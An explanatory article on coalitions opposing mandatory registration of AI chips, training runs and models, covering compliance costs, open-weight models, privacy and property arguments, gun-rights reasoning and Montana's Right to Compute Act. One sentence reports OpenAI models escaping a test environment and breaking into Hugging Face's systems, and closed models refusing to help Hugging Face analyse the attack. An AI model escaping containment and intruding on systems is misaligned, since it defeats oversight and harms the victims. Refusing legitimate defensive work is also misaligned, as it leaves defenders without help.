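# Political coalitions against mandatory registration of AI compute or models

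## What registering AI chips, training runs or models would require

Mandatory registration of AI would require companies, and perhaps some individuals, to enter their advanced chips, largest training runs or most capable models in an official record. Parts of such a system already exist. Developers of very large models have to notify the European Commission, and China's internet regulator keeps files on the algorithms behind popular online services. The United States has no general register of AI chips, though researchers have published designs for one since 2023. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposed one as recently as September 2026. Opponents of registration range from chip makers to some gun-rights advocates, who agree on little else. Their objections depend on what a register would require and who would have to comply.

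### Why regulators look at hardware

"Compute" means the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Training creates the largest single demand, with thousands of chips working for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers (parameters, or weights) that make up a model. The finished model is a file. Anyone who holds it can easily copy it, send it abroad, and run it on far fewer machines than training needed, so a state would struggle to track down every copy.

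Chips appeal as a target for regulation mainly because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the appeal to four properties. Big installations are hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few firms make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. The survey contrasts this with the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which spread easily because it was only an idea.

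Tracking hardware is still an imperfect way to track models. A satellite photograph of a data centre reveals little about the models inside it. A developer might also split one training run across many sites, or supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this gap. Splitting a run is less efficient, though, so it takes more chips in total, which makes it hard to avoid the register this way once it covers most of the world's chips.

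### Registration, reporting, licensing and checking

Registration is a duty to enter a person, object or activity in an official record, without needing permission. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues liken it to a "check-the-box activity" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal and technical study from Stanford University. Their standard American example is the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Someone who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days, and wilful failure to do so can bring five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. The AI proposals of 2023 would have required developers of advanced models to file details of architecture, size, training process and training data with a government database. The proposals differed on whether the public could see the database, but largely agreed that nobody should be allowed to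 operate an unregistered model.

A reporting duty is looser than registration. It requires someone to send specified information to an authority, once or at intervals, whether or not a register exists. For example, certain chip fabricators send quarterly reports about some of the companies whose designs they manufacture to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can impose civil penalties for breaches of the export rules, and the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

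Licensing, by contrast, makes an activity illegal until an authority permits it. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department began to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which it had previously banned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. The exporter must apply to BIS, which reviews each case. The application must state the chip's performance and how many units the applicant has shipped for use inside the United States, and must include certifications and supporting data, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An exporter who ships without the licence faces the same civil and criminal penalties.

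Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, make the seller responsible for vetting the buyer. A chip exporter collects the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and accounts, and keeps them on file for the Bureau of Industry and Security to examine. If an order looks wrong for the customer's business, the exporter has to ask why. It may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage talk of what the chips are for. An exporter that ships chips knowing the buyer means to divert them is liable.

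None of these duties guarantees that what people file is true. Filings can be verified by inspection, audit or technical signal. In location verification, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip answers using a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters or owners start the check when BIS asks for it, and that chip makers run the servers. A failed check would prompt an investigation but carry no penalty of its own. Nvidia is building a version of this, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some such mechanism on exported chips. In-person inspections can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with links to the server builder Super Micro over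 an alleged smuggling scheme in which dummy servers with serial-number stickers stood in for machines already on their way to China.

In practice, registration and licensing overlap. American pesticide "registration" involves a cost-benefit evaluation before approval, so it is effectively a licence. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 would require developers of sophisticated models to register with an independent oversight body and then get a licence from it to deploy them.

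### One chip, from factory to scrap

Two early designs show what a chip register would involve day to day. Cheng (2024) sketched an American scheme under BIS in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. A blog post from about the same time proposed an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. Neither has been set up, and the designs are now most useful as a list of practical problems.

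Registration begins at the factory, where the maker gives each chip an identifier and sends it to the register with the chip's specifications. Chips already have serial numbers, but a smuggler can move one from chip to chip, so the OHGOOD design puts a cryptographic key in the silicon itself. Comparable security components sell for under a dollar, while the chip sells for more than $40,000. This stage is the easy one because few companies are involved. Cheng counted two or three American vendors who would have to comply, with Nvidia and AMD holding over 95 per cent of the market, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registries as feasible in the near term for much the same reason.

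Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell, and some through distributors who supply a scattered network of small resellers. Under OHGOOD, buyer and seller would both confirm each transfer within about seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters more, because without it a seller could claim to have passed on chips that it still holds. Companies would name their true owners when they opened an account, to guard against shell firms. Cloud companies would also record rentals, because so much AI work runs on rented machines.

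The American version would be difficult to apply to chips resold abroad. Under present rules, Nvidia is not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips, unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert them. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, on the doctrine that "the law follows the goods", but tracing chips through its records usually requires its government's help. Cheng concluded that worldwide transfer reporting would require drastically expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the US government claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. He expected allies to protest.

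If someone bought a single card to play video games, OHGOOD would let that chip drop out of tracking and keep only a trace, such as the retailer's order number. A large operator that later bought the chip would have to register it again. *The Closing Window* (2026) also starts with a list of chips, but it recommends that governments do nearly the opposite by limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards renting, because chips in many hands are hard to find again.

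Someone also has to check that the entries are accurate. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommended pairing a registry with random inspections. Avellar and Grunewald instead propose that BIS draw serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip already smuggled to another country would probably miss that deadline. They expect little disruption, since operators at one American supercomputing centre were already replacing about 0.45 per cent of such chips a year as parts failed.

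When a chip is destroyed, lost or stolen, its owner reports it. A large batch of such reports would call for an inquiry, because owners could report diverted chips as destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody secretly repairs them. OHGOOD relied more on a financial incentive, a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's cost, which the current owner would get back over five years and would partly forfeit if the registry entry proved wrong.

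The draft treaty would use several years of manufacturers' sales records to reconstruct the stock of chips bought before a register opened, which is laborious but possible while there are few sellers. Proposals differ on who may read the register. OHGOOD would make it public by default, while Cheng's scheme would give the information to the US government. Cheng observed that a register restricts nothing by itself but makes later restrictions, such as a cap on an organisation's compute, easier to introduce. He counted this among the benefits, but an opponent can see it as a reason to resist registration.

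### Counting the operations in a training run

Rules about training runs, as opposed to chips, need a measure of size. The usual one is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single elementary calculation. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that a cloud company would use:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of running time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100, would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The calculation is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶. The run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, but would need about 289 days to reach the American order's threshold of 10²⁶.

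Three of the four numbers are easy to establish, but utilisation is less certain. At 30 per cent, the same run comes to 2.3 × 10²⁵. Where a cloud company cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would accept an estimate based on billed chip-hours and a default assumption, or on electricity use. A developer near a threshold therefore has some room to argue that its run falls below it. A customer could also split the work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part, so counting the whole run would probably require competitors to share information about their customers.

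### Two filing systems already in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do damage across the whole European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. This applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. In the notification, the provider shows that the model meets the threshold and may argue that it is still less capable or less dangerous than presumed. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models in the systemic-risk class.

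Providers file through a confidential online channel, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, though the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class. The duty to file took effect in August 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

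In China, registration depends on an online service's capacity to shape public opinion or mobilise people, not on computing power. Under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, the provider of such a service has ten working days from launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the filings. As issued, the rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which are small by European standards, but officials could also suspend a service from posting new content. Rules of August 2023 extended the filing to public chatbots and added a security assessment. Because officials reviewed those services before letting them launch, the filing came to work much like a licence.

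### Whether officials could run a register

Collecting registration forms takes less work than reading them. On the eve of enforcement, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Guha and colleagues had already made institutional capacity one of their main doubts about registration in the United States. They cite the federal register of clinical trials as a warning. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials shied away from punishing anyone, even though they could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues also worried that registering even a small fraction of existing models could overwhelm the office in charge, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already held over 120,000 in 2023.

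A threshold as high as 10²⁵ FLOP reduces that worry, because few developers can afford to cross it. But the right threshold may change over time. Guha and colleagues point out that better methods let small models do what once took large ones, and that users can add abilities to a registered model by training it further or connecting it to other software. They expect regulators to have to lower the threshold repeatedly. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about checks on cloud customers, have the opposite concern, that a fixed threshold will catch more and more ordinary users as computing power becomes more plentiful, and will have to be raised. Both could be right, so any legislature that writes a number into law faces an awkward choice about who may change it later.

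The Stanford group acknowledges that registration has real uses. When reports of harm come in, a register lets officials tell which system each report concerns. There is also some evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. But the group warns that a burdensome register could slow down outside researchers and open-source developers, who supply much of what is known about large models, and so leave the government knowing less.

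### The groups that object

Guha and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether Congress could pass any of these requirements, which several groups oppose. Chip makers do not want duties that continue after the sale and may put off foreign customers. Open-source developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they cannot say who is using them. Free-market groups expect the paperwork to protect the largest firms. Privacy advocates dislike the state holding a list of who owns which machines. Some gun-rights advocates, who have fought gun registers for decades, also object, although they have no stake in chips. Several of these groups share a spillover fear, the expectation that a register made for one purpose or group will later reach others.

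Groups that share a fear may not be allies. In a formal coalition, the members know they belong. They sign a common letter, agree on a position, perhaps pay for joint staff, and have someone who can bargain for them. Groups can also oppose the same bill separately, each lobbying its own allies in the legislature for its own reasons, without ever speaking to one another. Either way, they may form a blocking coalition, a set of groups that can together stop a measure whether or not they agree on an alternative. A sponsor counting votes may not notice whether the groups are formally allied. The difference is more likely to show when the sponsor offers a concession. An exemption for small owners might satisfy the open-source developers but do nothing for Nvidia. If the two have made no promises to each other, the developers are free to accept the exemption and drop their opposition.

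## The argument that registration favours large firms and restricts open models

Many open-source developers would not be won over by an exemption for small owners because they do not trust it. They argue, along with start-ups, venture investors and free-market groups, that registration would protect the companies that regulators worry about most. A large laboratory can afford each new duty more easily than a start-up can, and it can also pay lobbyists to shape the duty. A developer who gives a model away has no customer list to file and cannot recall the model, so it may be unable to comply however much it spends. The critics expect that as small and open developers give up, a few companies will come to control a technology that everyone uses, and outsiders will lose the chance to inspect it. Most of this case was built against licences, and parts of it are weaker against a proposal that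 only creates a register.

### The same bill for two budgets

Suppose complying with an AI law costs $500,000 a year, for a lawyer, an outside auditor and an engineer to keep the records. That is 10 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent for a laboratory that spends $5 billion. The start-up may have to do without two or three researchers. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, adds that a patchwork of state laws makes it even harder for start-ups to compete with "deep-pocketed platforms".

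The argument depends on how much registration costs, though. If registering meant filing a form that took $5,000 of staff time a year, the start-up would spend 0.1 per cent of its budget on it. That is still a thousand times the laboratory's share, but it would not put anyone out of business. There is little evidence on what such laws cost. Ramaswamy and Perault themselves complain that judges who have to weigh the costs of state laws against the benefits almost never have the data.

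Supporters of registration usually reply that a high threshold exempts small developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. On H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, which a start-up with $5 million could not afford. For a developer that could, a $500,000 compliance bill would add less than half a per cent to the cost.

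The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity argues that a threshold would give a promising start-up a reason to stay below "a certain arbitrary size" to avoid the costs that come with success. That could happen, but a company about to spend $140 million on one training run is unlikely to hold back just to avoid filing a registration form, though it might well do so if it had to wait a year for a licence.

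### Who asked for licences

The suspicion that incumbents want regulation began in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to set up a licensing agency for AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a similar position soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, responded that week with *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. It pointed out that OpenAI already had billions of dollars in backing, so Altman could easily recommend a system whose costs would discourage newcomers. It also saw no need for a new agency, since four federal agencies had said a month earlier that they would apply existing law to AI companies. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, added that large companies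 can influence the design of the requirements and so raise the cost of entry for more innovative rivals.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that licensing would fail as well as do harm. Malicious developers would ignore it, so the state would have to make data centres report their heaviest users. But training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, matching a language model that cost $140 million would cost about $3 million seven years later. As more people became able to afford such a model, the state would need increasingly intrusive surveillance. A compute threshold would "at most, buy a few years of time".

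They argued that the few licensed companies would supply everyone else, so thousands of applications built on one model would share its security flaws. An applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere, because every employer would use the same software. The licensed companies would also gain influence over policy, since they could dismiss outside critics as uninformed.

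The complaints that registration is unenforceable and that it is stifling are consistent if honest start-ups obey the rule and criminals do not. But even if only honest developers obeyed, officials would still learn about most of the largest training runs, which is much of what they want from a register.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own example also shows how much a threshold would exempt. Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days to train, for what they estimated at under $1 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth of the European threshold and a four-hundredth of New York's, so Falcon's makers would not have had to file anything under either threshold. Their point about falling costs is harder to answer, because cheaper training gives regulators another reason to lower the threshold, perhaps far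 enough to cover small developers.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Registering a model requires describing it and keeping the entry up to date. A company that sells access to a closed model can do this because it controls the machines on which the model runs, so it knows which versions exist and can withdraw one. A developer who publishes the weights lacks this control, since deleting the file from a website does not remove the copies that other people have already downloaded. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open-weight models, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

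Open models are hard to register because other people modify them after release. Suppose a laboratory in Paris publishes a model, and a university in Texas trains it further on medical texts. A hobbyist merges the university's version with another model and shrinks the result to fit on a laptop, and a company in Ohio builds a product on that. If the law makes the laboratory responsible for every version, that includes versions it has never seen. If everyone who changes the model has to register, the registry receives thousands of nearly identical entries from people who cannot say how the original was trained. If only the company has to register, versions that never become products go unrecorded. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons that drug-style approval suits AI poorly.

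Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, attributes the problem to a common assumption in technology bills that one company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens next. He proposes matching each person's duties to what that person knows and controls, rather than granting a blanket exemption. California legislators partly accepted this principle when they amended an age-checking law to exempt open-source operating systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to ordinary software, largely excluding free software supplied outside commercial activity and setting lighter duties for certain "open-source software stewards".

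Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an AI model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵, far beyond the reach of a university or hobbyist. The laboratory files once, when it releases the model, and nearly everyone who later uses or modifies it files nothing. A register can therefore accommodate open models if it records releases and ignores copies. But it could miss modifications that remove a model's safeguards, because these can take very little computing power.

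### The open-weight letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington began discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the White House to defend open models. The next day, 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published their own letter, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatures.

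The letter's signers asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and wanted targeted rules against unlawful uses of it. The letter does not contain the words "registration" or "licence". It is good evidence of which companies will defend open models when a ban seems possible, but much weaker evidence that they would oppose a requirement to register.

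Their interests vary. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and each additional model people run adds to demand for them. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the machines. Meta and Mistral publish open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Companies such as Uber and Spotify mostly buy AI, so they benefit from cheap models that do not tie them to one supplier. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that can build on a free model without training their own. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation exist to promote open software.

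OpenAI and Google's support is harder to explain, because both sell mostly closed models. Both signed the letter within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. They may have signed because it committed them to very little. The letter created no joint staff and named nobody to bargain for the group, although Nvidia started a separate Open Secure AI Alliance the following Monday.

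Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic also disputed the signers' claim that wide access helps defenders, arguing that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas a defence could take years to deliver. Supporters of open models could point to an incident that month, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models refused to help, so it turned to open models that it could run itself. The episode is a good reason to keep open models available,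 but defenders could still use them if their developers registered them.

Axios concluded that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. This undercuts the simplest version of the moat argument, that large firms as a class want regulation. Nvidia, for example, dominates its market but resists duties to track its chips, partly because it fears losing customers' trust. It is more plausible that makers of closed models would gain from rules that open competitors cannot meet. The conservative commentator Bolt (2026) was still making this narrower argument in September, in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*.

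### Record-keeping under California's AB 412

AB 412, a California copyright bill introduced in February 2025, would have made developers identify every registered copyrighted work in their training data. It would not have required registration of chips or models, but it drew one of the most detailed objections to AI record-keeping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, made its case in an article that Techdirt also published as *California's A.B. 412* (2025). EFF compared the Copyright Office's records to a card catalogue, which no program can search in bulk. In a letter to the state Senate, EFF (2026) added that one photograph on a website may be registered while the next is not, and that an owner may register a work after the developer has checked.

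EFF argued that large companies would hire compliance teams to try to meet AB 412's requirements, which independent developers could not do. The bill has no minimum size, so the usual reply that thresholds exempt small developers does not apply. EFF warned that it would bind "even two-person startups".

Legislators had exempted university and government research by the time of the letter. Under the text of 30 June 2026, which GovBuddy's *AB 412* reproduces, a developer would have 30 days to answer a copyright owner who asked whether it had used particular works. It would have to search only its own records and would not have to keep a standing list. Models trained entirely on freely published datasets would be exempt. That would help the most open projects, but not a developer who publishes a model's weights and keeps the training data private. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the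 bill back on 13 August.

EFF had called the bill "a gift to Big Tech", but the technology industry strongly opposed it, according to the Daily Journal's *California lawmakers push AI regulation bill amid industry backlash* (2025). Large developers had reason to dislike the bill, because the answers could help copyright owners sue them. Their opposition makes the word "gift" hard to defend, but it does not refute EFF, because they might still have coped better than their small rivals.

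The stronger part of EFF's objection concerns information that developers do not have, such as the copyright status of millions of web pages. A register would avoid this problem if it were limited to facts a developer does know, such as its own name, roughly how much computing power it used and when it released a model.

### Objections to a licence and objections to a register

Guha and colleagues assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four separate proposals, but critics often treat them as one. Americans for Prosperity and Reason wrote mainly about licences. Incumbents have a reason to capture a licensing process because officials can delay or refuse a licence. A register alone gives officials no such power, so an incumbent has much less to gain by influencing them.

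New York's RAISE Act requires only a brief filing. A large developer must give the state's Department of Financial Services its name and contact details, and identify its owners if it is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Large developers also share the department's costs, so small ones do not pay for the system. However, a large developer must file before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

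Other objections apply to a register almost unchanged. Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about enforcement still apply, because a developer can ignore a filing duty as easily as a licence requirement. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a discussion by Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff, is based on the principle that governments should "regulate use, not development". Someone who holds that view will object to any duty that begins when a developer trains a model, however short the form.

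Critics also group registration with stricter controls because they expect one to lead to the other. In November 2026, before New York's law had taken effect, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed successor with compulsory independent audits and possible limits on companies' computing power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Neither proposal is law. But a start-up far below the threshold has nothing to file today, so it opposes a bare register mostly because of what it expects legislators to do next.

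## The argument from privacy, property and free expression

Some people would oppose a register even if it cost nothing to join and never led to a licence. They see a computer as a general-purpose tool for thinking and speaking, and they regard a government list of those who own powerful ones as dangerous, whatever the government intends to do with it. Free-market groups have built a legislative programme called the "right to compute" on this view, and Montana enacted the first such law in 2025.

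### The computer as a tool of thought

The argument starts from the premise that a computer amplifies human thought, as the abacus and the slide rule did. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that wants light regulation of new technology, sets out this premise in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). The same computer can hold a diary, design an engine part, and run a language model that helps its owner think about an illness or a lawsuit, so an official who knows only that someone owns a computer knows almost nothing about how they use it.

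AI makes this argument stronger. Most people use AI by sending their questions to a company, which can keep a record and may have to give it to a court. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record. A list of people with machines that can do this would therefore single out those who have arranged to use AI in private. Even if the officials who made the list had no interest in identifying these people, a later government would inherit the list.

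Opponents of AI licensing sometimes compare it to typewriter licensing in communist Romania. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, describes the Romanian rules in *Remember Typewriter Licenses?*. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government enforced them from 1983, apparently to stop people printing leaflets against it. Anyone who wanted to buy or keep a typewriter had to apply to the police, who could refuse people with a criminal record or those they considered a danger to public order. Successful applicants had to hand in a sample of the machine's letters and numbers, report a loss or theft within 24 hours, and use the typewriter only at home. If the police withdrew a licence, the owner had ten days to sell the machine to a state shop.

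The comparison is a stronger argument against licensing than against registration, because the Romanian police could refuse permission. The type sample could also help them match an anonymous leaflet to a typewriter by the machine's small quirks. A chip register could not be used this way, because a chip's serial number does not appear in the text that a model writes. Some of the paperwork is uncomfortably similar, though. Under the OHGOOD design, owners would also report every transfer, loss and theft, and a government that already had those records would only need to add the power to refuse permission.

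### Leaks, limits on ownership and protected speech

The privacy objection is that a registry could leak or be searched by officials. When a chip sells for $40,000, a thief who saw an entry with an address and a count of 100 chips would know where to find $4 million of hardware. An agency could also search its own registry without the warrant that police usually need to look inside a house for a particular machine. A legislature can reduce these risks by collecting less, keeping the entries confidential and forbidding other uses, although opponents doubt that such promises would last. A high registration threshold probably helps most, because it can exempt household machines. A company with 10,000 chips in a warehouse has trade secrets to protect, but owning the chips reveals nobody's private thoughts. Privacy is thus a strong objection to listing household machines and a much weaker one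 to listing data centres.

The property argument is about who has to justify a restriction. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They argue that the state should punish harmful conduct instead of regulating access to computing power. They concede that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, set its thresholds high enough to cover only the largest developers, but they object that it would have made a threshold of any size easier to impose later.

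A legal challenge to mandatory registration would probably fail under ordinary American law. Courts usually judge economic regulation by the "rational basis" test. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* explains that a law passes this test if a judge can think of any reason for it, even one the legislature never considered. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, wants to reverse the burden of proof so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty", as he put it in the institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

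One reply to the property argument is that registering property does not take it away. Governments register land and cars, and a land register protects owners by giving them proof of ownership. OHGOOD might likewise help owners recover stolen chips. But most American states require registration only for cars used on public roads. A hobbyist with a server in the basement can argue for a similar exemption, though that argument is harder to make for a data centre that draws tens of megawatts from the public grid.

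NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, relies more on expression. Its *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) argues that nobody can fully exercise the rights to speak, innovate and own property today without a right to use technology. American courts have accepted since the 1990s that source code can be speech, though they give governments more room to regulate what the code does when it runs. Chips are not code, so the argument also depends on the claim that a burden on a tool of speech is a burden on speech.

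That step has some precedent. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The Court objected partly because the state exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, which left a few large papers paying most of the tax. An AI company could make the same objection to a registration threshold that only a handful of developers cross. But Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a chip register would cover banks and oil companies as well as AI laboratories.

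The Court has also recognised that disclosing a list of names can endanger the people on it. In 1958 it refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, to hand over its members' names, because people known to be members had lost their jobs and faced violence. Chip owners have no such history of reprisals, so they would struggle to rely on this case. Their argument would be stronger if a government had already used a list of computer owners to find its critics.

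### How gun-rights writers apply their reasoning to AI

Many gun owners oppose registration because they fear that a list would help a government confiscate guns. Congress has barred federal agencies from building a general registry of gun owners. A few gun-rights writers now apply this reasoning to AI.

*OSD 384*, an issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, objects to the control that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed the US government over their models. It considers this control potentially worse for freedom than any gun-control law. People usually defend technology with the First Amendment, which protects speech, but the newsletter argues that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, fits AI better. It reads the Second Amendment as accepting that some technology is dangerous and that the safest course is to spread it widely, so that good uses can counter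 bad ones.

Most of the other arguments depend on computers being harmless tools. The typewriter comparison persuades people because treating a writing machine as a weapon seems absurd. Open Source Defense's argument would hold even if AI were a weapon, which makes it useful to people who take AI's dangers seriously. It is less promising as a legal argument, because a court would first have to accept that an AI model is an "arm". It also doesn't address what happens if attack is easier than defence, as Anthropic says it is with engineered viruses.

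Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* makes a practical argument against the campaign group ControlAI, which wants to license advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The article concedes that the state can find large data centres, which are as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory. But like Kapoor and Narayanan, it predicts that falling costs will make the rules ineffective, once people can develop advanced AI in a basement as they can already print guns at home.

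The writer still accepts some limits and suggests keeping AI away from dams, power plants and most weapons, and capping the resources an AI program can use. Enforcing that cap would require knowing how much computing power a program was using, so the gun-rights writer's proposal may also require records. One annoyed reader objected to equating a constitutional right with the regulation of software.

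Neither article calls for a campaign against a chip register or reports that a large gun-rights organisation, such as the National Rifle Association, has lobbied on one. No gun-rights group appears on the list of witnesses for Ohio's right-to-compute bill. The articles show how easily gun-rights reasoning can be applied to AI, but they are poor evidence that gun owners would mobilise over it.

### Montana's test

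The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) turned the arguments from property and expression into law. Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it with help from the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank. The state Senate backed it unanimously at second reading, according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. An early version would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but the final text requires only that their operators have a risk-management policy.

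The central provision covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or lawfully use "computational resources" and so infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the demanding test that American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

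- making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk-management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from harmful deepfakes
- stopping nuisances that data centres cause

Other interests can qualify. The definition of computational resources is wide enough to include analog tools, so it would cover an abacus.

Supporters of Montana's law sometimes understate how strict its test is. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) says the law makes government prove a "legitimate interest" in regulating computation, but that is roughly what a state already needs under the rational-basis test, and the law requires much more.

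### A Montana chip register in court

Suppose a Montana agency requires everyone who owns a data-centre AI chip to file their name, their address and the chip's serial number, and bans the use of unregistered chips. An owner sues.

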